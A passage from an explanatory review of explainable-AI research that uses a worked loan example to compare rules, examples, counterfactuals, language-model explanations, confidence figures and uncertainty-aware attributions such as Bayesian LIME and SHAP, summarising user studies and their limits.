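| Weights | Income +3, debt −2 | How many points an approval takes |
| Rule | "We refuse anyone who earns 3 or less and owes more than 1" | Whether a debt of 1 would be low enough |
| Similar past case | "We once lent to someone who earned 3.1 and owed 2.1, and they did not repay" | Which of the two figures was the problem |
| Sentence | "Your debt is too high for your income" | How much lower it would have to be |

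Suppose the applicant wants to know the highest debt the lender would accept at their income, and considers eight answers equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 1.75. The applicant then has 3 bits of uncertainty. The rule excludes the three answers above 1, which removes 0.68 bits. The weights, the past case and the sentence exclude none of the eight. The counterfactual explanation that a debt of 1 would have led to approval excludes the four answers below 1, which removes 1 bit. Together, the rule and the counterfactual leave a single answer and so remove all 3 bits, while their separate reductions add up to only 1.68 bits.

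The past case is useless for this question, but it is the only one of the four that contains evidence about repayment, because it comes from the lender's records rather than the model. That evidence is weak because the lender could just as truthfully have picked a borrower who repaid, as the model estimates about 27 in 100 such borrowers do.

### Form, scope and comparison

An explanation's form is separate from the choices in the previous sections. The rule in the table covers a group of applicants, but a rule can also cover one person or, like the lender's full formula, everyone. Examples can be cases close to one applicant or typical approvals and refusals that together represent the whole model.

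An example is contrastive if its outcome differs from the one being explained, so the colleague who got the loan is a contrastive example and another refused applicant with similar figures is not. A semi-factual is in between, because a feature changes but the outcome stays the same. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested sentences such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", with and without a reason (a fair credit score). People chose the version with the reason as more useful 69% of the time. For the refused applicant, the semi-factual "Even if you owed only 1.25, we would refuse" excludes the same three answers as the rule.

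Examples can also be real or invented. Participants in *Comparables XAI* (2026) were willing to consider an invented case similar to their own over a less similar real one, but trusted the invented one somewhat less.

Some combinations work badly, such as using weights to compare two people. If the lender compares the applicant's weights with the colleague's, income contributes 3 points for the applicant and 4 for the colleague, while debt contributes −2 and −0.4. The colleague is ahead by 2.6 points, and 1.6 of those appear under debt, although both people owe the same amount. The applicant could reasonably take this for a mistake. A rule such as "From an income of 4, we count only a fifth of your debt" avoids the confusion.

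### Rules against examples

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules and examples in two experiments with 45 people each. A fictional system advised patients with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, and participants without diabetes imagined being the patient.

The rule group might read that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The example group would read about a similar cold day when the same advice was correct, and about a day at 31 degrees when a normal dose was correct. Both kinds of explanation were therefore contrastive. A control group saw only the advice. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so none contained the errors that a real method might introduce.

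In the first experiment, participants practised on 18 cases, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The rule group named the right factor significantly more often than the other two groups, and the example group did no better than the control group. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice itself. The rule group also rated their understanding of the system higher than the control group rated theirs, but across all participants, these ratings did not correlate with successful prediction (r = −0.007).

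The control group named the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the task may have been too intuitive for explanations to help much. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time, and feedback during practice let participants discover this. Both explanation groups followed its advice more often than the control group but did not make significantly more correct decisions. The evidence for this persuasive effect is strong for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), and the analysis excludes one participant in the rule group who rarely followed the advice. With about 15 people per group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement in decisions.

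### What the reader has to infer

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, classify explanations by the reasoning they require. They borrow three styles from the philosopher Charles Peirce:

- An inductive explanation shows similar cases, and the reader infers the rule.
- An abductive explanation highlights influential parts of the input, and the reader infers which of them caused the result.
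- A deductive explanation states both the cause and the rule, so the reader only has to decide whether to believe it.

The researchers tested the styles on 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, which could be right or wrong. They also varied the AI's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data or a better model could reduce.

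Examples made people agree with the AI more often in both tasks, even when it was wrong. Cau and colleagues suggest that this happened because the program chose only examples from the class the AI had predicted. If the AI mistakes an untidy 4 for a 9, the user sees three 9s that look a lot like it and no 4s.

Highlights made people agree less with the AI when it was certain and more when it was uncertain. This is roughly the opposite of what a designer would want, and the researchers have no explanation for it. When the AI was uncertain, deductive explanations lowered agreement on digits and raised it on reviews. But the deductive explanations for digits were sentences, while the other two styles were pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning style from the effect of the presentation.

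In a companion study, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell shares, a task that is hard for both people and machines. The inductive explanation was a table of three similar past days, the abductive one showed SHAP weights as colours, and the deductive one listed conditions.

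When the AI was confident, people made the right decision 52.5% of the time with weights, 50.5% with rules and 43.0% with examples. When it was not confident, they did best without any explanation, making the right decision 52.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that weights and rules encourage appropriate trust in a confident AI.

That conclusion is too strong. The AI was right in half of the selected cases at both levels of confidence, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Each percentage is based on about 92 decisions, and a gap of 9.5 points between two groups that small could easily be chance. The published regression also compares each style with no explanation, not with examples. The finding that examples had no clear effect here is more believable, though they had been persuasive for digits and reviews. Comparing rows of market indicators takes more work than seeing that two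 digits look alike.

### Ratings, results and presentation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions, such as what someone would prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Participants then rated its explanations on 30 statements, giving a total score between 30 and 210.

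| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Importance of each feature | 167 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

People rated probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and rated only counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, trust or how often people followed the agent. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including plausible ones for the wrong answers. There was no model whose reasoning participants could understand or misunderstand, so the ratings measure how clear the explanations seemed.

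Probabilities and expert shares both give a percentage for each answer, but they differed by 21 points in how explanatory they seemed. The probabilities were in a table and the expert shares were in a sentence that attributed the figures to experts, which was enough to produce the gap.

Many comparisons of explanations vary content and presentation together. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) has a better design because it varies them separately. It compares feature importance with two kinds of counterfactual, one that gives a single value (a debt of 1) and one that gives a range (any debt up to 1), and presents each as sentences, as a table and as a picture.

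Recent comparisons have not found one form to be best either. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested weights, rules and counterfactuals with software that forecasts the outcomes of business processes. The counterfactual group scored lowest, at 1.85 out of 4. Before seeing any explanation, however, it had scored only 1.70, compared with 2.14 for the weights group, so its low score reflects the people in the group more than the form of explanation. In the high-accuracy condition, participants given rules ended up most confident in their decisions (4.07) and those given weights least confident (3.61).

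The form of an explanation can also affect whether people's confidence in their answers is a good sign that they are right. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out what goal an AI agent was pursuing. More confident people were right more often with one kind of explanation but wrong more often with another.

### Explanations written by language models

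*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) divides explanations of language models into highlighted words, free text and chains of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). Highlighting single words can miss how words relate. For example, when a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney, the important feature is the match between the name in the claim and the name in the evidence. Newer methods therefore score pairs of words or whole phrases.

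Free text has no such limits, and researchers usually classify it by how they obtained it. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" produces a chain of thought, while asking the model to justify an answer it has already given produces a post-hoc explanation. This made little difference when Hong and Roth asked language models to predict another model's answers. Post-hoc explanations improved accuracy by only about one percentage point more than chains of thought did.

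Users of commercial products often see neither kind. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries of the reasoning instead. In their experiment, participants who saw summaries judged 56.2% of answers correctly, 2.4 percentage points more than those who saw no explanation. Participants also rated the full reasoning and the summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

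Sun says a good written explanation should be faithful (match what the model does), plausible (make sense to a reader) and useful (help the reader reach a goal). Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but not faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a strange explanation may come from a bad explanation method or from a bad model that the method describes correctly.

Researchers disagree about how to test faithfulness. One common test is to change the input slightly and check whether the answer and the explanation change together. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests don't suit language models, because these models are too sensitive to wording. Adding "Please answer this question" can make a model's answers worse, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was false. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful.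 A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any record of how it arrived at the answer, so real introspection is unlikely.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps predict the model's other answers. Explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, and they contained information that an outside observer could not supply.

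The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An explanation can state a criterion that a model usually applies and still not describe the calculation that produced the answer. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it is not enough for an auditor who has to make sure the lender doesn't also use postcodes.

Stating such a criterion also seems to help people. Hong and Roth read their participants' notes and found that explanations worked best when they contained a principle that applied directly to the next question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, people had to guess. Yet people's confidence rose far more than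 their accuracy.

Fluency probably accounts for part of that gap. When a person gives a clear, detailed reason, it is some evidence of knowledge, because such a reason is hard to produce without any. But a language model can write one just as easily for a wrong answer. If 95% of its explanations read well when the answer is right, and 95% also read well when it is wrong, then a well-written explanation gives the reader no evidence that the answer is correct.

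*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants more confident and more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time with an explanation, less often than without one. Participants who saw an explanation were also less likely to ask a follow-up question that might have exposed the error.

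In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the text that a language model added to charts helped people more if they had less experience with such charts. The researchers' analysis suggests that people trusted the explanations more because they felt they understood them.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) asked 20 volunteers 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. A language model's step-by-step explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Persuasion could produce the same gains, because people who simply believe a mostly correct model also become more accurate and confident.

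A language model given only the applicant's figures and the decision would probably write that a debt of €2,000 is too high for the applicant's income. It could give much the same explanation to someone who earns €1,000, whom the lender would refuse even with no debt.

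## Confidence: how sure the model is, and why

The lender could send the applicant a number, such as the estimated 0.27 chance of repayment, instead of a sentence that may be persuasive but wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such a number counts as an explanation.

### Is a confidence figure an explanation?

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) distinguish uncertainty estimates from explanations. They argue that an uncertainty estimate helps people decide how far to rely on a model but gives no justification when the model is wrong. The lender's model gives 0.27 both to the applicant, who earns 3 and owes 2, and to someone who earns 5 and owes 20, so neither can learn the reason from the figure alone.

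Lim and Dey included certainty among the things users ask about. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys explanation methods that take account of uncertainty, and one of its categories covers methods that treat uncertainty as an explanatory signal in its own right. Chen and colleagues found that explanations derived from the model, such as feature weights, can't show where it errs to someone with no intuition about the task. A confidence figure can show this if someone has checked it against the outcomes of cases the model did not learn from, because those outcomes are new evidence.

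Even in the survey, the line between an explanation and a report of uncertainty is unclear. The survey excluded papers that report a prediction's uncertainty without building it into the explanation, but it leaves open whether a feature's value shown with its variance is an explanation or just a descriptive statistic.

Much of the dispute is about which uncertainty an explanation should address. A confidence figure helps people judge whether a prediction is correct, but does little for someone who wants to know how the model works. It also raises the question of why the model isn't more confident, which some newer methods try to answer.

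### When 0.27 means 27 in 100

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For the lender, this means that

P(repayment | estimate = p) = p

for every estimate p. If 27 of 100 borrowers with an estimate of 0.27 repaid, the model is calibrated at that point. If 40 repaid, it is too pessimistic. The usual remedy is to set aside some past cases, called a calibration set, and use their outcomes to correct the estimates. The lender would need borrowers from before it adopted the model, because it now refuses everyone below 0.5 and never learns whether they would have repaid.

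A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between applicants. If half of all applicants repay, a model that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who will repay from those who won't. A calibrated estimate can also be wrong for a recognizable group. Suppose 100 borrowers have an estimate of 0.27. Fifty of them earned 3 and owed 2, and 20 of those repaid. The other 50 earned 5 and owed 20, and 7 of those repaid. In total, 27 of the 100 repaid, which matches the estimate, but the repayment rate among people like the applicant, who earned 3 and owed 2, was 40%.

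### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as whether a borrower happens to fall ill. Epistemic uncertainty, the reducible kind, comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A single prediction of 0.27 doesn't show how much of each kind is present.

One way to separate them is to train several models. Suppose the lender has five that predicted past repayments equally well. They might all give the applicant 0.27, or they might disagree.

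| Five estimates | Mean | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.84 bits | 0.84 bits | 0 |
| 0.07, 0.17, 0.27, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.84 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.08 bits |

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean estimate, H(0.27), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the five models' estimates. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part, which equals the mutual information between repayment and the choice of model. This is how much the lender's uncertainty about repayment would fall, on average, if the lender learned which of the five models was right.

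The most pessimistic model gives the applicant a 1-in-14 chance and the most optimistic one almost an even chance, so a figure as small as 0.08 bits can reflect a large disagreement. When the models disagree this much, the lender has a reason to gather more information or ask a person to review the file. When they all agree on 0.27, more records of the same kind would not help, and the lender can only refuse or charge for the risk. In their survey, Löfström and colleagues list how users should respond to each kind of uncertainty as an open question.

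The split also depends on what the lender records. If it began to record whether an applicant's job is permanent, some of what had looked like chance would become predictable. An epistemic uncertainty of zero shows only that these five models agree. If all five had the same jump in their predictions at an income of 4, they would agree about an applicant who earns 3.99 and could all be wrong.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

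The survey found three main families of methods. Bayesian methods, which 17 of its papers used, assign a probability to each possible version of the model and update these probabilities with data. Monte Carlo dropout, which requires less computation, runs one neural network many times on the same case, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

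Conformal methods use a calibration set to produce a range or set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They need few assumptions, mainly that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The guarantee holds on average over many cases, so it doesn't ensure a 90% chance for any individual case.

Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, use a related method called Venn-Abers calibration. It calibrates the model's estimate twice, once as if the applicant had repaid and once as if they had not, which gives a high and a low probability. A formula then combines them into a single estimate:

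p = high / (1 − low + high)

The ranges 0.20 to 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.35 both give a single figure of 0.27. The wider range indicates more epistemic uncertainty, but an applicant who received only the single figure would not see that.

### Explaining the uncertainty

An uncertainty attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the uncertainty instead of the prediction. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe a method by Florian Bley and colleagues that has three steps:

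1. Run several versions of the model on the same case.
2. Calculate a feature attribution for each version.
3. For each feature, take the variance of its contributions across the versions.

Suppose the lender's five disagreeing models all add 3 points for the applicant's income but subtract 3.6, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 points for the debt. The variance is zero for income and about 0.75 for debt. Income affects the score more on average, but all the uncertainty comes from debt, so the lender should collect more cases with similar debts.

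The method can also report uncertainty that isn't there. If one model adds 3 for income and subtracts 2 for debt, and another adds 4 and subtracts 3, both give a score of 1. Each feature's contribution varies, but the prediction doesn't. (Many researchers would call this variation uncertainty in the explanation itself.)

Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary propose ensured explanations, which show what changes to the features would make the model more certain. Their program changes one feature at a time, or several together, and records the new probability and the width of its range. A change counts as ensured if it narrows the range. In one example, lowering a wine's chloride level from 0.06 to below 0.04 made the model both more certain and more confident in its rating.

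A single case can have dozens of alternatives. For house prices in California, the program produced about 74 per case when it combined features and had 500 calibration cases, and about half were ensured. The researchers therefore rank alternatives by

(1 − |w|)(1 − U) + wP

where U is the width of the range, P is the probability of the outcome the model originally predicted, and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that the user chooses. They recommend 0.5, which favours changes that make the model surer of its original prediction.

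This setting would be bad for the refused applicant. Suppose owing 4 would raise the probability of non-payment to 0.95, with a range 0.05 wide, and owing 1 would lower it to 0.50, with a range 0.10 wide. At w = 0.5, owing 4 scores 0.95 and owing 1 scores 0.70, so the top suggestion is to borrow more. At w = −0.5, owing 1 scores 0.20 and owing 4 scores 0, so owing 1 ranks first.

The paper reports no test with users, and its motivating example shows a more basic problem. A doctor is unsure whether a patient has cancer and wants to reduce the model's uncertainty. An ensured explanation might be that the model would be more certain if the patient were younger, but that describes a different patient and leaves the doctor unsure about this one. Ensured explanations make more sense for a winemaker, who can change a wine's chlorides, or the applicant, who can pay off debt.

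### Tests without users

Löfström and colleagues searched two databases for their survey on 5 April 2025 and kept 46 papers. They identify three roles for uncertainty in explanation:

- as information for the user, such as a statement of confidence or risk
- as a way to qualify or constrain an ordinary explanation
- as a check on whether an explanation is stable and reliable

The paper's conclusion gives a somewhat different list of roles that includes improving the training data. The field's vocabulary is also unsettled, and the survey's table marks ten of the 46 papers as unclear about which type of uncertainty they study.

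The survey's main criticism is that most papers evaluate the model's accuracy or stability, with little attention to people. This is probably fair for new methods, but the survey's selection rules make the problem look worse than it is. They exclude experiments that only show people a confidence score if the score doesn't affect the explanation, and several such experiments exist.

Schiller and colleagues want to make the technical tests more consistent. They adapt four properties from an established list for ordinary explanations and add a fifth, conveyance.

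| Property | What it requires | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The highlighted features really drive the uncertainty | Replace those features and see how the uncertainty changes |
| Consistency | The same case gets the same attribution | Repeat the calculation with different random numbers |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar attributions | Change the case slightly |
| Compactness | A few features account for most of the uncertainty | Calculate the entropy of the attribution |
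| Conveyance | Uncertainty added to a feature shows up in its attribution | Make a feature extreme and see whether it rises in the ranking, or compare the attribution with a mathematical approximation |

The researchers tested attributions for a model that rates wines from 11 measurements and one that recognizes handwritten digits. On the wines, gradient-based methods were clearly better than LIME and SHAP at consistency and conveyance. When the researchers made a feature extreme, it rose in the gradient methods' rankings, as it should, but fell in LIME's, on average by the equivalent of a drop from second place to sixth. They had predicted poor results for LIME and SHAP because Bley and colleagues' method isn't valid for explanations that rely on random sampling.

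The tests often contradicted each other. When the researchers repeated SHAP's wine attributions, one similarity measure gave 0.96 out of 1, while another, which compares only the order of the features, gave almost zero. The two tests of conveyance were practically uncorrelated. On the digit images, every method ranked the altered patches lower than before.

Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. That seems right, but at least one of the conveyance tests may be measuring something else, since two tests of the same property should agree at least somewhat.

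### What confidence does for users

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) ran an early experiment that many later ones build on. Seeing the model's confidence led their 72 participants to follow its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but did not make their decisions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes the unchanged accuracy to a lack of complementary abilities, since people also struggled with the cases where the model's confidence was low. Local explanations improved neither trust nor accuracy, but only nine people saw them.

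A loan officer could have the same problem. Suppose the model is sure about 60 of 100 applications and gets 57 of them right, and is unsure about the other 40 and gets 22 right. If the officer decides those 40 alone and also gets 22 right, the total is 79, the same as accepting every prediction. If the officer gets 30 right, the total is 87. The confidence figure is equally good in both cases, but using it to hand over the unsure applications raises the total only when the officer is more accurate on them than the model.

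Papantonis and Belle gave 112 people a similar task, predicting whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants first practised on 12 cases with feedback. In each of the 16 main cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's help and then answered again. There were four groups, each of which saw more of this help than the one before. The model was right 75% of the time.

| What the group saw | Significant gain over their own first answers? | Significantly better than the model's 75%? |
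|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Yes | No |
| Prediction and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus the model's recall for each income class | No | Yes |
| The same, plus local and global SHAP explanations | No | Yes |

Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, but the evidence is mixed because people who saw only the prediction also improved. The last two groups had also started out ahead of the others, so their lead over the model may partly reflect who was in them. The evidence is clearer that help mattered most when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was high. In those cases, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four groups.

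The evidence that explanations improved understanding is much stronger. In a test after the main task, 64.3% of the people who saw explanations could name the most influential feature for a given person, while nobody in the other three groups could. Guessing should have produced some correct answers, so the others probably all found the same wrong feature plausible. The explanation group was also better than the prediction-only group at predicting the model's answers and at choosing changes that would alter them, but it was no better at detecting the model's errors.

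People also used the recall figures. Recall is the share of a class that the model correctly identifies, and it was 91% for people who earned less than $100,000. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a low income, those who knew this figure switched to the model's answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only its confidence. But recall is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. A lender that approved everyone would have a recall of 100% for people who repay, even though its approvals wouldn't distinguish them from people who default.

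*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments, one on loans and one on hiring, with 242 participants in total. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and either a local explanation or a more general one based on rules or the whole model. The published regression implies the following participant accuracy when the AI was right.

| | General explanation | Local explanation |
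|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High AI confidence | 73% | 81% |

Cau and Spano call confidence the strongest predictor of human accuracy, but displaying it may not have caused the difference in accuracy. Every participant saw the AI's confidence, and cases that are easy for the AI are probably easier for people too. The advantage of local explanations is better evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random.

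When the AI was wrong and unsure, local explanations made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to copy its mistake, and people who don't much enjoy it less likely. The result rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The text gives copying rates between 11% and 28%, while the regression, which uses the hiring task as its baseline, implies 62% to 81%. The effect has the same direction in both, but its size is uncertain.

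### When confidence feeds overreliance

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in its predictions but is right only 75% of the time. A loan officer who would have been right 85% of the time alone will do worse by trusting that figure and following the model. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mismatch on 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right half the time.

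People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched the quality of the advice (high confidence and right, or low confidence and wrong), and by 2 points when it didn't. People abandoned correct answers for wrong advice more readily when the advice was labeled high confidence, and they usually rejected correct advice labeled low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues conclude that designers need to calibrate confidence properly. But they call single answers "calibrated", while calibration normally describes a whole set of answers. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80% sure is still wrong one time in five, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The confidence labels matched whether the answer was correct in eight puzzles and failed to match in seven, so the experiment shows that people follow such labels even when they carry almost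 no information. It didn't test how much a realistic, well-calibrated system would help.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they follow a recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds that people would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. This helps people keep a correct answer, but it also makes them less likely to fix a wrong one.

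If a confidence figure alone is easy to misuse, explaining the uncertainty might help, but the first results are modest. In an experiment with about 200 people, Sun compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but neither kind of explanation changed their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

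*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a much smaller study, in which five medical experts classified blood cells with a model's help. With uncertainty scores alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding explanations of the uncertainty made them more confident in predictions that were right and certain, and less confident in those that were wrong and uncertain. The explanations did not help when the model was wrong but its uncertainty score was low.

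## How certain the explanation itself is

An explanation can be little more reliable than a guess even when the model predicts with high confidence. Many popular methods estimate the values in an explanation from a limited number of queries to the model, and the result depends on choices the user rarely sees.

### One refusal, several weights

Suppose the lender uses LIME, which fits a linear formula to random variations of a case, to explain the refused applicant's score. In the model, €1,000 of debt costs 1 point at incomes below 4 and 0.2 points from 4 upwards. If debt varies independently of income, and equally in both groups, the fitted weight for debt is the average of the two effects:

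weight = −(1 − 0.8q)

Here q is the share of variations with an income of 4 or more, with each variation counted in proportion to its LIME weight. The applicant is one point short, so the weight determines how much debt they would pay off.

| q | Weight for debt | The applicant would pay off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | €1,000, which is right |
| 10% | −0.92 | €1,087 |
| 25% | −0.80 | €1,250 |
| 40% | −0.68 | €1,471 |

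The lender's model is the same in every row. If LIME used only 20 equally weighted variations, each with a 25% chance of an income of 4 or more, the share with such an income would be 10% or less in about one run in eleven and 40% or more in about one in ten. With 2,000 variations, the runs would give similar weights, nearly all between −0.82 and −0.78, but the applicant would still pay off about €250 too much.

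### Where the variation comes from

The explanation can vary with random sampling and with the width of the neighbourhood, which influences q. SHAP explanations depend instead on a baseline. SHAP measures a feature's contribution by replacing its value with values from other cases, called the background. The answer can differ between baselines and still be correct for each. Compared with a customer who earns 3 and owes 1, the applicant scores one point less, all because of debt. Compared with a customer who earns 5 and owes 1, the applicant loses 3.2 points for income and only 0.6 for debt.

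The background is often a random sample of about 100 cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model confidently refuses a loan. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three.

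To find out where such disagreement comes from, the researchers ran SHAP five times per case on four datasets, either retraining the model each time or keeping the model and drawing new backgrounds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and rerunning SHAP caused more on the larger ones. The researchers could not fully control the other randomness inside SHAP, so the new backgrounds may not explain all of the disagreement from rerunning it. Disagreement persisted even when the model was very confident.

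Retraining matters because the data rarely determine a single best model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* shows this with simulated credit scores from a simple linear formula. Five kinds of model predicted the scores well, but their SHAP values differed. All five ranked recent credit inquiries first and credit history second. Their rankings differed only in the order of the last two features, whose true importance was nearly equal (25 and 24).

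Features that rise and fall together cause a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose the lender records both total debt and monthly repayments, and each retrained model is equally likely to rely more on one or the other. A fixed ranking with debt first is wrong for half the models, while a ranking that follows each model can change with every retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning it orders every pair of features) at once. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but the two features tie.

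### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when someone repeats the calculation or changes the case slightly. It is faithful if it matches what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a standard measure of each:

infidelity = average of (δ·φ − (f(x) − f(x − δ)))²

max-sensitivity = largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any y within a distance r of x

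Here φ is the list of weights, f is the model, x is the case and δ is a change to x. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted from the weights with the actual change. Max-sensitivity measures how much the weights can change between neighbouring cases. Lower values are better for both.

The table applies these ideas to the debt weight. It tests infidelity with a single change, a €1,000 cut in the applicant's debt.

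| Explanation | Infidelity for the refused applicant | Change in the weight between incomes of 3.99 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 for everyone (the global average) | 0.16 | 0 |
| LIME with many samples and q = 25% | 0.04 | Almost 0 |
| The exact local weight | 0 | 0.8 |

The most faithful explanation is the least stable, because the model itself changes abruptly at an income of 4. But faithfulness and stability do not always conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that smoothing the weights over a neighbourhood can improve both.

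Hwang and colleagues found that replacing SHAP's random background with a few cluster averages made its explanations more repeatable, but they could differ sharply from those calculated with the full training data. This is because the averages define a different baseline, and SHAP explains each prediction relative to its baseline.

### An interval for each weight

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that report a range for each weight. They describe the model's output for a variation z as

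f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε has variance σ²/π(z)

The weight π(z) is larger for variations close to the case, so the formula must fit them more tightly. The method starts with vague prior distributions for φ and σ² and updates them with the model's predictions. The middle of each interval is the feature weight that ordinary LIME or SHAP would give with the same definition of closeness.

This leaves two kinds of uncertainty. The interval around φ reflects the limited number of samples, and halving its width takes about four times as many. The error ε reflects how badly a linear formula fits the model. More samples shrink the interval's width toward zero, but they can't remove the misfit. For the refused applicant, the interval would narrow around −0.80 and exclude the correct value of −1. The interval alone would give no warning of this, so the lender would have to report the misfit as well.

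Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the weights obtained from 10,000 samples. The intervals contained those weights 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the intervals predict what further sampling would show, but it doesn't test whether the final weights describe the model well.

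The Bayesian versions were also 53% more stable on average when the researchers altered the cases slightly. The intervals themselves probably contributed little to this, because the researchers also used a new sampling method in this test, which queries the model where the linear formula is least certain.

Later methods are designed to produce narrower intervals. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) shows narrower intervals than two Bayesian versions of LIME for sample cases from a credit dataset and an income dataset. A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the right weight. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with the variation in SHAP values across models retrained on resampled data, which is a more demanding comparison.

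### A distribution of explanations

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from uncertainty about the model's parameters. They sample several plausible models, calculate an attribution for each and summarize the results. The lender's five models from the previous section, which agree about income but not about debt, would give this summary:

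| Summary | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution | +3 | −2.16 |
| Range | +3 to +3 | −3.6 to −1.1 |
| Median | +3 | −2.0 |
| Models in which it counts for more than 2.5 points | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The last row is the basis for an agreement set, which contains the features that pass a chosen threshold in a chosen share of the models. If the lender sets the threshold at 2.5 points and requires features to pass it in at least four of the five models, the set contains only income.

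When the explanation method is itself random, the total variance has two parts:

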